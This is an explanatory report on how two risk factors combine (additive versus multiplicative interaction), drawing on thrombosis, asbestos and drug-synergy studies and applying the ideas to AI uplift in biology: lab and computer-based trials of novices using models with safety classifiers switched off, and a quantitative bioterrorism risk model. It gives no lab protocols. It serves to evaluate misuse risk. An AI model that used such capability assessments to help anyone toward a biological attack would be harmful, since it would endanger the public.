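Factor V Leiden is an inherited mutation that weakens one of the body's mechanisms for limiting blood clotting. Oral contraceptives also make clots more likely. Vandenbroucke, Koster and colleagues (1994), in *Increased risk of venous thrombosis in oral-contraceptive users*, studied 155 Dutch women aged 15 to 49 who had had a first deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg. The 169 controls were mostly friends or acquaintances of patients.

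A case-control study doesn't measure rates directly, because the researchers decide how many people with and without the disease to include. Vandenbroucke's team got around this with local records, which showed about 2.1 first thromboses per 10,000 women a year. At that rate, 155 cases would come from about 740,000 woman-years. They divided this total among the four groups in the same proportions as the controls and obtained the following rates per 10,000 woman-years:

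| | No contraceptive pill | Contraceptive pill |
|---|---|---|
| **No mutation** | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| **Mutation** | 5.7 | 28.5 |

The pill added 2.2 cases per 10,000 among women without the mutation and 22.8 among carriers. Carriers on the pill would be expected to have 7.9 cases per 10,000 if the effects of the pill and the mutation added, and about 21 if they multiplied.

Only two controls both carried the mutation and used the pill, which makes the 28.5 very uncertain. With one such control, the estimate would have been about 57, and with four, about 14. All three estimates are well above the additive expectation, but they fall on both sides of the multiplicative one. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for age, in which the combined effect was 1.2 times the multiplicative expectation, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 9.7. That interval includes exact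 additivity, which would be about 0.3 on this measure.

A better estimate comes from comparing pill use among carriers with thrombosis to pill use in the whole control group. This comparison works because scientists had only just discovered the mutation, so carriers had presumably used the pill about as often as other women. The researchers estimated that the pill multiplied carriers' risk by 4.0, with an interval of 1.8 to 8.9. If the effects were additive, the pill would raise carriers' rate only from 5.7 to 7.9, a factor of 1.4, which is below that interval.

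The same assumption lets us test for multiplication using the patients alone. *A Tutorial on Interaction* shows that if two factors are unrelated in the population, any association between them among people with the disease measures the departure from multiplication. Among the carriers with thrombosis, 25 used the pill and 10 didn't, a ratio of 2.5. Among the other patients, 84 did and 36 didn't, a ratio of 2.33. Dividing 2.5 by 2.33 gives 1.07, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.5. Multiplication therefore fits these data well, though the true combined effect could still be half or twice what multiplication predicts.

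Vandenbroucke and colleagues were reluctant to recommend testing every woman before she starts the pill, despite the size of the interaction. About 4% of women carry the mutation, so finding 10,000 carriers would mean testing 250,000 women. Even if all those carriers would otherwise have taken the pill, keeping them off it would prevent only about 23 thromboses a year, most of them minor. Other contraceptive methods fail more often and have their own harms.

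The table below shows the combined risk and both expectations as multiples of the baseline. Its second row uses lung cancer data from 1986 that *A Tutorial on Interaction* analyses.

| Data | Each factor alone | Additive expectation | Combined | Multiplicative expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos and smoking, 1979 | 5.2 and 10.9 | 15.1 | 53.2 | 56.7 |
| Asbestos and smoking, 1986 | 6.1 and 8.6 | 13.7 | 40.9 | 52.6 |
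| Asbestos and smoking, pooled case-control studies | 1.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Asbestos and smoking, pooled cohorts | 2.7 and 6.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| Mutation and pill, 1994 | 7.0 and 3.7 | 9.7 | 34.7 | 25.9 |

### How the scale can reverse the verdict

In the first four rows, the combined risk is above the additive expectation but below the multiplicative one. From the same data, one researcher could truthfully report a positive interaction on the additive scale and another a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale.

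VanderWeele gives an example in which the risk is 2% with neither factor, 5% with only the first, 7% with only the second and 12% with both. If the effects were additive, the combined risk would be 5 + 7 − 2 = 10%, so they are super-additive by 2 percentage points. If they were multiplicative, it would be 5 × 7 / 2 = 17.5%. The 12% risk is only 0.69 times that, so the effects are sub-multiplicative.

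A little algebra shows why the scales disagree. Subtracting the additive expectation from the multiplicative expectation gives

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) / p00

which is the product of the two separate effects divided by the baseline risk. In VanderWeele's example it is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5 points, the distance from 10% to 17.5%. If both factors have separate effects, this gap can't be zero. The combined risk can match one expectation or neither, but never both, so there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales. Saying only that two factors "interact" on some scale therefore adds nothing to saying that each has an effect.

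The formula also shows that the choice of scale matters little when each factor raises the risk only slightly, as was true of required steps. But if each of two factors makes the harm ten times as likely, the expected combined risk is 19 times the baseline on the additive scale and 100 times on the multiplicative scale.

VanderWeele (2019), in *The Interaction Continuum*, replaces the question of whether two factors interact with a ranking of how they do. The idea is to hold the baseline and the two separate risks fixed and see what changes as the combined risk falls. With the same 2%, 5% and 7%, the main stages are:

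| Combined risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| Above 17.5% | More than multiplicative, and so also more than additive |
| 17.5% | Exactly multiplicative, and more than additive |
| Between 10% and 17.5% | More than additive but less than multiplicative |
| 10% | Exactly additive |
| Between 7% and 10% | Less than additive, though each factor still adds risk |
| 7% | The weaker factor adds nothing once the stronger is present |
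| Between 5% and 7% | The weaker factor lowers the risk if the stronger is present |
| Between 2% and 5% | Each factor lowers the risk if the other is present |
| Below 2% | Having both is safer than having neither |

The two scales disagree about the direction of the interaction only in the third row. From 7% downward, at least one factor has no effect or the opposite effect in the presence of the other, whether risks are subtracted or divided. *A Tutorial on Interaction* describes such a reversal in a trial where most breast cancer patients did better on a treatment that included the drug tamoxifen, but women under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without it.

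### The case for counting harms

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist who wrote several of the standard works on interaction, argued that the additive scale should be the default. Thompson and Zhao recount that by 2007 the STROBE statement, a set of guidelines for reporting observational studies, described a consensus that the additive scale was more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions.

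The main reason to compare risks by their difference rather than their ratio is that the difference shows how many people an intervention would help. In the 1986 data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking and 4.5% with both. If preventing asbestos exposure removed its entire effect, preventing it for 1,000 smokers would avoid about 36 cancers, while preventing it for 1,000 non-smokers would avoid about 6. Yet asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 in non-smokers and by 4.7 in smokers, so a health agency that targeted the group with the larger ratio would prevent far fewer cancers.

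Equal ratios can also give false reassurance. The pill multiplies the risk of thrombosis by about the same amount whether or not a woman has factor V Leiden, but it causes about ten times as many extra clots among carriers. A doctor who looked only at the ratios might wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when choosing a contraceptive.

Despite this, researchers rarely report interaction on the additive scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals. Of these, 61% assessed interaction in some form, but only one study reported a measure of additive interaction. The likely reason is that the usual software for analysing yes-or-no outcomes produces ratios automatically.

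This argument for the additive scale is convincing if someone already knows the four risks in the population where they plan to act. It is less helpful for predicting what will happen in a population with a different baseline, or for estimating the combined risk when nobody has measured it.

### The case for ratios

Ratios may carry over from one group to another better than differences do. In Hammond's data, smoking multiplied the death rate by about 11 in men without asbestos exposure and by about 10 in men with it. The number of extra deaths from smoking varied far more, from 112 per 100,000 in the first group to 544 in the second. Someone who knew only the effect of smoking in the general population would have predicted its effect on insulation workers quite well by multiplying, but would have greatly underestimated it by adding.

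Meta-analyses combine studies whose participants often have very different baseline risks, so they can show which measure varies less. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites an analysis of 125 meta-analyses, in which risk differences varied between studies by more than chance would explain in 47% of cases, compared with 35% for odds ratios. In a second analysis, of 78 meta-analyses, the figures were 35% for risk differences and 27% for risk ratios. These gaps are modest, and part of them may arise because the test for variation is better at detecting it on one scale than on the other.

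The other main argument is about causes. If a disease develops in stages and two factors act on different stages, their effects multiply, for the same reason that effects on different required steps do. *Annual Research Review*, an article on disorders such as autism, uses this reasoning to defend the multiplicative scale in that field, where early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later ones act on that group. It accepts the additive scale for public health.

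However, risk ratios can't stay constant at every baseline, since a factor that makes a harm ten times as likely can't do so for someone who already has a 20% risk. The ratio for smoking also changed in the pooled asbestos cohorts, where smoking multiplied the risk by 6.4 without asbestos exposure but only by about 3.3 with it. Multiplying the separate effects would have overestimated the combined risk by a factor of two, while adding them would have underestimated it by about 9%.

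*Interaction in Theory and in Practice* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023) explains that statistical fit can't show which scale is correct, even with more data. An additive model and a multiplicative model, each with an interaction term, both have four adjustable numbers to match four risks, so both fit perfectly. The paper recommends reporting both scales, as does *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

Specifying the purpose of an estimate resolves much of the dispute. An analyst deciding which exposure to remove, or from whom, needs the difference in risk. An analyst predicting an unmeasured combined risk has to assume something about how the factors work, and neither scale is a safe default. An assessor with separate estimates for two AI capabilities could at least calculate the combined risk expected on each scale. If the two results were close, the choice of scale would hardly matter, but if they differed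 by a factor of four, as they did for the insulation workers, the assessor would need evidence about how the harm comes about. Even then, the actual combined risk can be higher or lower than both results.

### What an interaction reveals about mechanism

Rothman also had a theoretical reason for preferring the additive scale. In 1976 he proposed treating a disease as the result of "sufficient causes", each a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable. One set might include both smoking and asbestos, and another might include smoking but not asbestos. If a sufficient cause contains both factors, some people will develop the disease when exposed to both but not when exposed to only one.

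Under certain conditions, the four risks are enough to prove that some people are harmed only when both factors are present. p10 includes everyone who would be harmed by factor A alone, and p01 includes everyone who would be harmed by factor B alone. Together these groups can't make up more than p10 + p01 of the population. If p11 is larger than that, the remainder must be people harmed only by the combination. In Hammond's data, 602 exceeds 58 + 123 = 181, so at least 421 deaths per 100,000 man-years were of this kind, provided that the rates reflect the true effects of the exposures. Vandenbroucke and colleagues drew the same conclusion about thrombosis.

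This test is stricter than checking for super-additivity because it doesn't add the baseline back in. VanderWeele's example of 2%, 5%, 7% and 12% is super-additive but fails the test, since 12% does not exceed 5% + 7%. Super-additivity is enough only if neither factor ever protects anyone. That assumption seems reasonable for smoking and lung cancer, but less so for alcohol and stroke, where drinking might prevent some strokes and cause others.

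VanderWeele describes a hypothetical population in which a protective effect makes the combined risk super-additive, even though nobody is harmed only when both factors are present. The risks are 0.4% with neither factor, 0.5% with the first alone, 0.6% with the second alone and 1.0% with both, which is 0.3 points above the additive expectation of 0.7%. The first factor protects 0.4% of people from a harm they would otherwise suffer, but the second harms these same people whether or not they have the first. The protection makes the first factor's separate effect look small, and it disappears when both factors are present.

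Even when risks pass the strict test, this shows little about the biology. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the example of a disease with two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. These risks pass the strict test because 0.10% is more than 0.02% + 0.05%. Some people get the disease only because they had both factors, even though the factors never affect each other inside the body.

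Inferring the mechanism from an additive or multiplicative pattern is just as hard. A multiplicative result could come from two independent stages, or from a one-stage disease in which the factors reinforce each other. *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* describes most of the mathematical models involved as "convenient fictions" that a large enough sample would reject. For AI, a super-additive result would likewise show that some harms depend on both capabilities, but not which steps each one helps with.

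### What observational data cannot settle

Researchers did not assign the insulation workers to smoke, so smoking may have been related to how much asbestos they were exposed to. If smokers tended to do the dustiest jobs, heavier asbestos exposure would explain some of the excess deaths in the group with both exposures, and the interaction would look larger than it is. To claim that changing either exposure would alter the other's effect, researchers have to rule out alternative explanations for both, whereas a study of one exposure has to do so only for that exposure.

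Randomizing one factor removes confounding only for that factor. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a trial randomly assigns homeless adults to a housing programme and finds that it prevents more hospital stays among people with part-time jobs than among those without. This is a sound reason to offer housing to employed people first, but it doesn't show that finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them, because employment might only be a sign of better mental health.

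Mistakes in recording exposure can also create or hide an interaction. If asbestos had no effect on non-smokers, their true death rate would be 11 with or without exposure. But if 8% of the asbestos workers recorded as non-smokers had really smoked, with a death rate of 602, the group's apparent rate would be about 58, the same as the published figure. In 1985, Berry and colleagues compared records of asbestos workers' smoking habits made during life with records made after death. The later records listed 4 of 12 supposed never-smokers as having smoked. The later studies also found an effect of asbestos without smoking, so the published 58 is unlikely to be entirely an error, but it is much less certain than the 602.

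The choice of cut-off matters when a factor varies by degree. *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes*, a study of heart patients, found a super-additive interaction between high levels of two substances in the blood. When the researchers used a higher cut-off for one substance, the estimates were in the same direction but less precise, and only one of the three measures of additive interaction remained statistically significant. AI capabilities also vary by degree, so an interaction measured at one level might not hold at another.

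Finally, people with both exposures, or with only the rarer one, can be scarce. An early report on the insulation workers, *Relation of cigarette smoking to risk of death of asbestos-associated disease*, could not establish whether their work raised the risk of lung cancer in non-smokers. In the thrombosis study of 324 women, the two controls with both risk factors account for about half of the statistical uncertainty in the unadjusted estimate of the departure from multiplication. Vandenbroucke and colleagues estimated that a more reliable answer would require a study several times larger. Adding only women without the mutation would have helped very little, because the smallest groups limit the precision.

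## Controlled experiments on combined effects

Assigning both factors at random removes the confounding that weakens the asbestos evidence. In a two-by-two factorial experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to receive neither factor, only A, only B or both. The four groups are then alike on average in everything else, including characteristics nobody recorded. Each group's success rate estimates one cell of the table, so (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00) estimates the interaction without any assumption about how the factors work.

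The design also needs fewer participants than testing each factor separately. In a trial of 400 people, 200 get coaching and 200 don't, and half of each group also gets planning help. This one trial can measure the main effect of both factors about as precisely as two separate trials of 400. A factor's main effect is its average effect across people with and without the other factor. In the invented example where coaching adds 2 percentage points without planning help and 4 points with it, the main effect of coaching is 3 points.

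### What it costs to detect an interaction

Interactions are much harder to measure than main effects. Suppose researchers divide N people evenly among the four groups, and individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, works out as follows:

- A main effect is the average of N/2 people minus the average of the other N/2. Each average has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/N and a standard error of 2σ/√N.
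- The interaction combines four averages, each from N/4 people and each with a variance of 4σ²/N. Variances add even when the averages are subtracted, which gives 16σ²/N and a standard error of 4σ/√N.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that an interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a study needs four times as many people to estimate an interaction as large as the main effect, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

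In a 2018 post, Gelman considers a study with 80% power to detect a main effect, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. He asks what power the study has to detect an interaction half that size. The main effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only 0.7 times its standard error, and the power is about 11%. If 1,000 teams ran such a study, about 110 would report a significant interaction. All of them would exaggerate its size by a factor of at least 2.8, and about four would get its direction wrong.

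The sample-size multiple depends on which effect the interaction is compared with. Estimating a separate effect, p10 − p00, uses only half the participants, so its standard error is closer to the interaction's. Detecting an interaction as large as a separate effect takes twice the sample, and detecting one half as large takes eight times the sample. *Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019) points out that main effects and interactions appear equally easy to detect under another common way of coding the factors. That coding only rescales the interaction, so detecting it takes as many people as before.

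The research-methods blog Data Colada gives a similar warning for follow-up studies. If 100 people were enough to detect an effect in a two-group study, a follow-up needs about 800 to show that a second factor reduces the effect by 70%. The blog also describes the common mistake of inferring an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in another. Suppose coaching adds 4 points with planning help and 3 points without it, each with a standard error of 1.9. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 2.7, which is no evidence of an interaction.

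However, the sixteenfold figure is based on an interaction smaller than the main effects. The interaction can be larger when two factors help with different required steps. In the earlier example with risks of 1%, 5%, 5% and 25%, it was 16 percentage points, four times the effect of either factor alone. By the same kind of calculation, a trial of roughly 360 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A moderately large experiment could therefore detect the largest interactions, which are also the most worrying, but miss smaller ones.

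### Drug combinations

Pharmacologists have studied combined effects experimentally since at least the 1930s. They have far better data than anyone has about AI, because they can vary the dose of each drug and repeat the test on fresh cells. Yet they still use two definitions of "no interaction". *What is synergy?*, a review of the subject, identifies Bliss independence and Loewe additivity as the two major ones.

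Bliss independence assumes that each drug works in its own way, regardless of the other. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each cut tumour growth to 40% of normal. Together they should cut it to 40% × 40% = 16%. The drugs are synergistic if growth falls below 16% and antagonistic if it stays above that. Rewritten in terms of the fraction affected, this becomes the formula for independent alternative routes. Bliss's own example, according to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, was an organism killed by two compounds, which might damage different vital systems.

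Loewe additivity starts from doses instead. Its basic principle is that a drug can't be synergistic with itself, so swapping part of a dose for an equivalent amount of the same drug must count as no interaction. Let d1 and d2 be the doses in the combination, and let D1 and D2 be the doses of each drug that would produce the same effect alone. The drugs are additive if

d1/D1 + d2/D2 = 1

A sum below 1 means that the combination needed less drug than expected, which is synergy. A sum above 1 is antagonism.

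The two definitions can give opposite answers for the same data. Suppose two drugs have the same effects when used alone:

| Dose of either drug alone | Cells killed |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% |
| 1.5 units | 30% |
| 2 units | 50% |

A researcher combines 1 unit of each of two drugs and kills 30% of the cells. Each dose alone kills 10%, so Bliss independence predicts 10 + 10 − 1 = 19%, and the drugs are synergistic by that measure. But 1.5 units of either drug alone would also have killed 30%, which is less than the 2 units used in the combination. The Loewe sum is therefore 1/1.5 + 1/1.5 = 1.33, and because this is above 1, the drugs are antagonistic by the Loewe measure.

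If the combination had killed 50%, the Loewe sum would be 1. The Bliss prediction would still be 19%, so the drugs would look strongly synergistic even if both bottles contained the same drug. This would happen because the second unit kills four times as many cells as the first. *Drug Combinations*, another review, notes that the two models can give very different results, depending on how S-shaped the dose-effect curve is.

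*The many dimensions of combination therapy* argues that Bliss's and Loewe's definitions address different cases, since Bliss had in mind drugs that act on different targets and Loewe drugs that act on the same one. Someone who knows how the drugs work can therefore choose between the definitions. The epidemiologists' dispute over scales also depended on knowing how the causes work.

Loewe's definition would be difficult to apply to AI, because it requires a full dose-response curve for each factor and capabilities have no natural unit of dose. The choice between Loewe's and Bliss's definitions still matters, as in the case of CSIS's ladder, where an attacker needed one rung from each of two capabilities. The pair is additive under Loewe's definition, because two rungs from either capability would have had the same effect. Neither capability achieves anything alone, so the pair is synergistic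 under Bliss's definition, which is the more useful classification for estimating risk.

### The Active Site trial

The best laboratory evidence on AI assistance comes from a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and all of them had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to groups.

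The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols and no teacher. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged whether each sample met the criteria without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks.

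| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

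Four people completed all three core tasks with AI and five without it. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This surprised most of the forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters' median predictions were completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

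The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but the tasks proved much harder. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The gain in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance overall. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. However, attendance could depend on how well the work was going, so the comparison of everyone assigned to each group is more reliable. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A model fitted after the trial to pooled data from all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical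 task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why gains on single tasks can disappear

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, AI helped with two of the three core tasks but did not raise the number of people who completed all three. The paper attributes this mainly to small numbers. So few participants completed all three tasks that one or two lucky ones could change the result, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

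The individual results also show how strongly the tasks depended on each other. If the three core tasks had been independent, the chance of completing them all would be the product of their success rates, which is 1.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, or about one person in each group. In fact, five people completed all three without AI and four did with it, so people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. This was partly due to the trial's design, which required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Differences in ability or persistence probably account for much of the rest.

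The single-task rates put only loose limits on the joint result. In the AI group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, so anywhere from 0 to 12 people could have completed all three core tasks. In the internet-only group, the possible range was 0 to 9. AI could have raised the success rate on every task and still reduced the number of people who completed all three, if the improvements went to people who failed another core task. Of the 9 people who produced virus without AI, 5 also completed the other core tasks, compared with 4 of the 14 who did so with AI.

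Cloning limited how much gains on other tasks could improve the joint outcome. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at it, and AI didn't measurably help. The largest gain was in cell culture, where more than half of the internet-only group succeeded anyway. An additional person who succeeded at cell culture but not at cloning added nothing to the joint outcome.

The planners had assumed that AI would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5% and at virus production from 42% to 63%, with only a small gain in cell culture. They allowed for a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which raised their joint estimate without AI from about 13% to 18.8%. They were right to allow for dependence, but doing so couldn't correct single-task estimates that were several times too high.

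A later analysis suggests that the difficulty with cloning was partly bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reconstructed what the AI group had done from laboratory notebooks and transcripts. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 77 participants had chosen the right materials, so when only 12 succeeded, lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The revised counts were:

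| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people who reached the practical stage with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original coding. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the practical work. Still, better models could help more people reach a workable plan, which would make their existing practical skills more useful.

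### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues used models of about the same age and found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, all doable on a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.5 times higher.

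On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, again higher than the experts' 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5%, higher than the assisted novices' 25.3%.

Both studies used mid-2025 models, so newer technology can't explain the gap between their results. However, the studies measured very different outcomes. A written answer can be correct even if the person submitting it couldn't do the work, and a language model can supply the whole answer. Models working alone often did better than the novices they assisted. In the laboratory, participants had to turn advice into physical results and succeed at several tasks in a row. Joe Torres, an Active Site researcher, told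 Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

One exception among the computer-based tasks, a long virology problem, may reflect an interaction. Novices scored 53% on it with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less searching for AI to do. If so, the paper and the AI were partial substitutes. Testing this would require two more groups that didn't get the paper.

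### What newer models change

Models have improved a great deal since these trials. Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the errors that had misled Active Site's participants, and handled badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' advice, and only another laboratory trial could show how many more novices would succeed.

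In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't using. A user who knows what hint to give might therefore get much more from the same model than a novice, which would be an interaction between expertise and AI.

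### AI experiments with four cells

Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring the interaction between expertise and AI, but they tested experts only without AI. How experts with AI would score is hard to estimate from the other three groups, because the answer depends on how the two effects combine. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they would score 45% if the effects added, 67% if the odds ratios multiplied, and an impossible 121% if the ratios of the scores multiplied. Even the three groups tested aren't fully comparable, because expertise can't be randomly assigned and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

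In an earlier study, published in 2024, OpenAI tested all four combinations of expertise and GPT-4 access by giving 50 experts and 50 students either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. The larger gain for experts is a super-additive pattern, but neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them is very uncertain. The quality of a written answer is also a distant proxy for the probability of harm.

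Hong and colleagues tested for interactions in the laboratory, with success at cell culture as the outcome. The odds ratio for AI fell by about 32% with each standard deviation of prior biology experience, but the interval ran from a 66% fall to a 36% rise. Nearly all the participants were novices, so even a precise result would have been weak evidence about experts. The intervals also illustrate that interactions are harder to estimate precisely than main effects. The top of the interval was twice the bottom for the main effect of experience and four times the bottom for the interaction. On the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, the interaction's interval was therefore twice as wide, which matches the doubling of the standard error that the formula predicts.

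Other AI experiments change several things together. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The cost of making a protein fell to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698. The biggest jump in performance came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools, but they improved the biological materials at the same time. Without a round that changed only the tools and another that changed only the materials, no one can tell how much each contributed or whether they interacted.

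No published AI experiment appears to have measured all four cells for an outcome close to real harm, such as completing a full sequence of laboratory work. Active Site's trial couldn't do so because its AI group had access to all of the models' abilities at once. A model that explained procedures well but gave bad advice on materials could produce the same overall result as one that was mediocre at both. As METR (2026) notes, the trial also didn't separate the models' abilities from participants' skill in using them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

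Separating the effects of two capabilities would take at least four groups. One could have no AI, one a model restricted to laboratory coaching, one a model restricted to planning, and one a model that helps with both. The restrictions would have to hold even if participants phrased planning questions as laboratory questions. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, and adding another model would be straightforward. Recruiting enough participants would be harder. Suppose the success rate were 5% with neither capability, 10% with either one alone and 20% with both. Detecting the 5-point interaction with 80% power would take about 4,900 people, or 32 times as many as Active Site recruited. Detecting the effect of one capability alone would take about 860.

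Researchers could use fewer participants by measuring an intermediate step instead of the full sequence, but the result would be less informative about the final risk. Trials also can't test some factors. Researchers can't randomly assign people to want to cause an epidemic, so estimates of how willingness to attack interacts with ability have to come from a model of how attacks happen.

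## Quantitative models of AI misuse

Risk models can estimate the risk from combinations of capabilities that no experiment could create. An analyst breaks a harm into parts, such as how many people could attempt it, how many would, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. The analyst estimates some parts from good data and others by judgement, then can change one estimate, or several at once, and recalculate the risk.

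In the GovAI model of bioterrorism, Righetti raises two numbers for people with a science degree. The share who could make a virus in a laboratory (ability) rises from 1% to about 10%, and the number of those able people who would try in a given year (willingness) rises from 0.03 per million to 1 per million. The table below shows the expected number of deaths a year from epidemics that lone attackers start.

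| | Willingness unchanged | Willingness raised |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability unchanged** | About 2,000 deaths | Under 33,000 |
| **Ability raised** | Under 10,000 | Over 100,000 |

If the two effects were additive, both changes together would give at most 33,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 41,000 deaths. The model's estimate is at least 2.4 times that.

Nobody has observed any of these four numbers, and the interaction comes from the model's structure, not from data. Righetti multiplies ability by willingness because an attack requires both, so the effects are bound to be super-additive. The multiplication also assumes that people who become able with AI's help are as willing as similar people who were already able.

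### Who becomes capable, and who would try

Righetti's full model multiplies five numbers to estimate the annual risk: how many people have the relevant education and enough money, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how many would try in a given year, and how likely a release is to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Multiplying that risk by a sixth number, deaths per epidemic, gives the expected deaths.

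The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. Official statistics show how many people hold science degrees, and historical epidemics give some idea of possible death tolls. Willingness to attempt an attack is much harder to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might plausibly have attempted an epidemic attack, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year. Plots to assassinate US presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1. The model uses 0.03 for science graduates.

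In the main scenario, AI crosses two thresholds together. A randomized trial finds that AI coaching raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and a panel of security experts rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. (Active Site's trial, which tested only parts of the laboratory process, found no such gain from mid-2025 models.) The table shows how Righetti changes the model in response. The last two rows are products of the central estimates above them.

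| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

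(Righetti's summary gives 33% instead of 26% for operational success, which makes little difference to the results.)

Righetti's simulations draw each number from a range. In them, the total number of capable people rises 11-fold, from 89,000 without AI to 981,000 with it, but the annual risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

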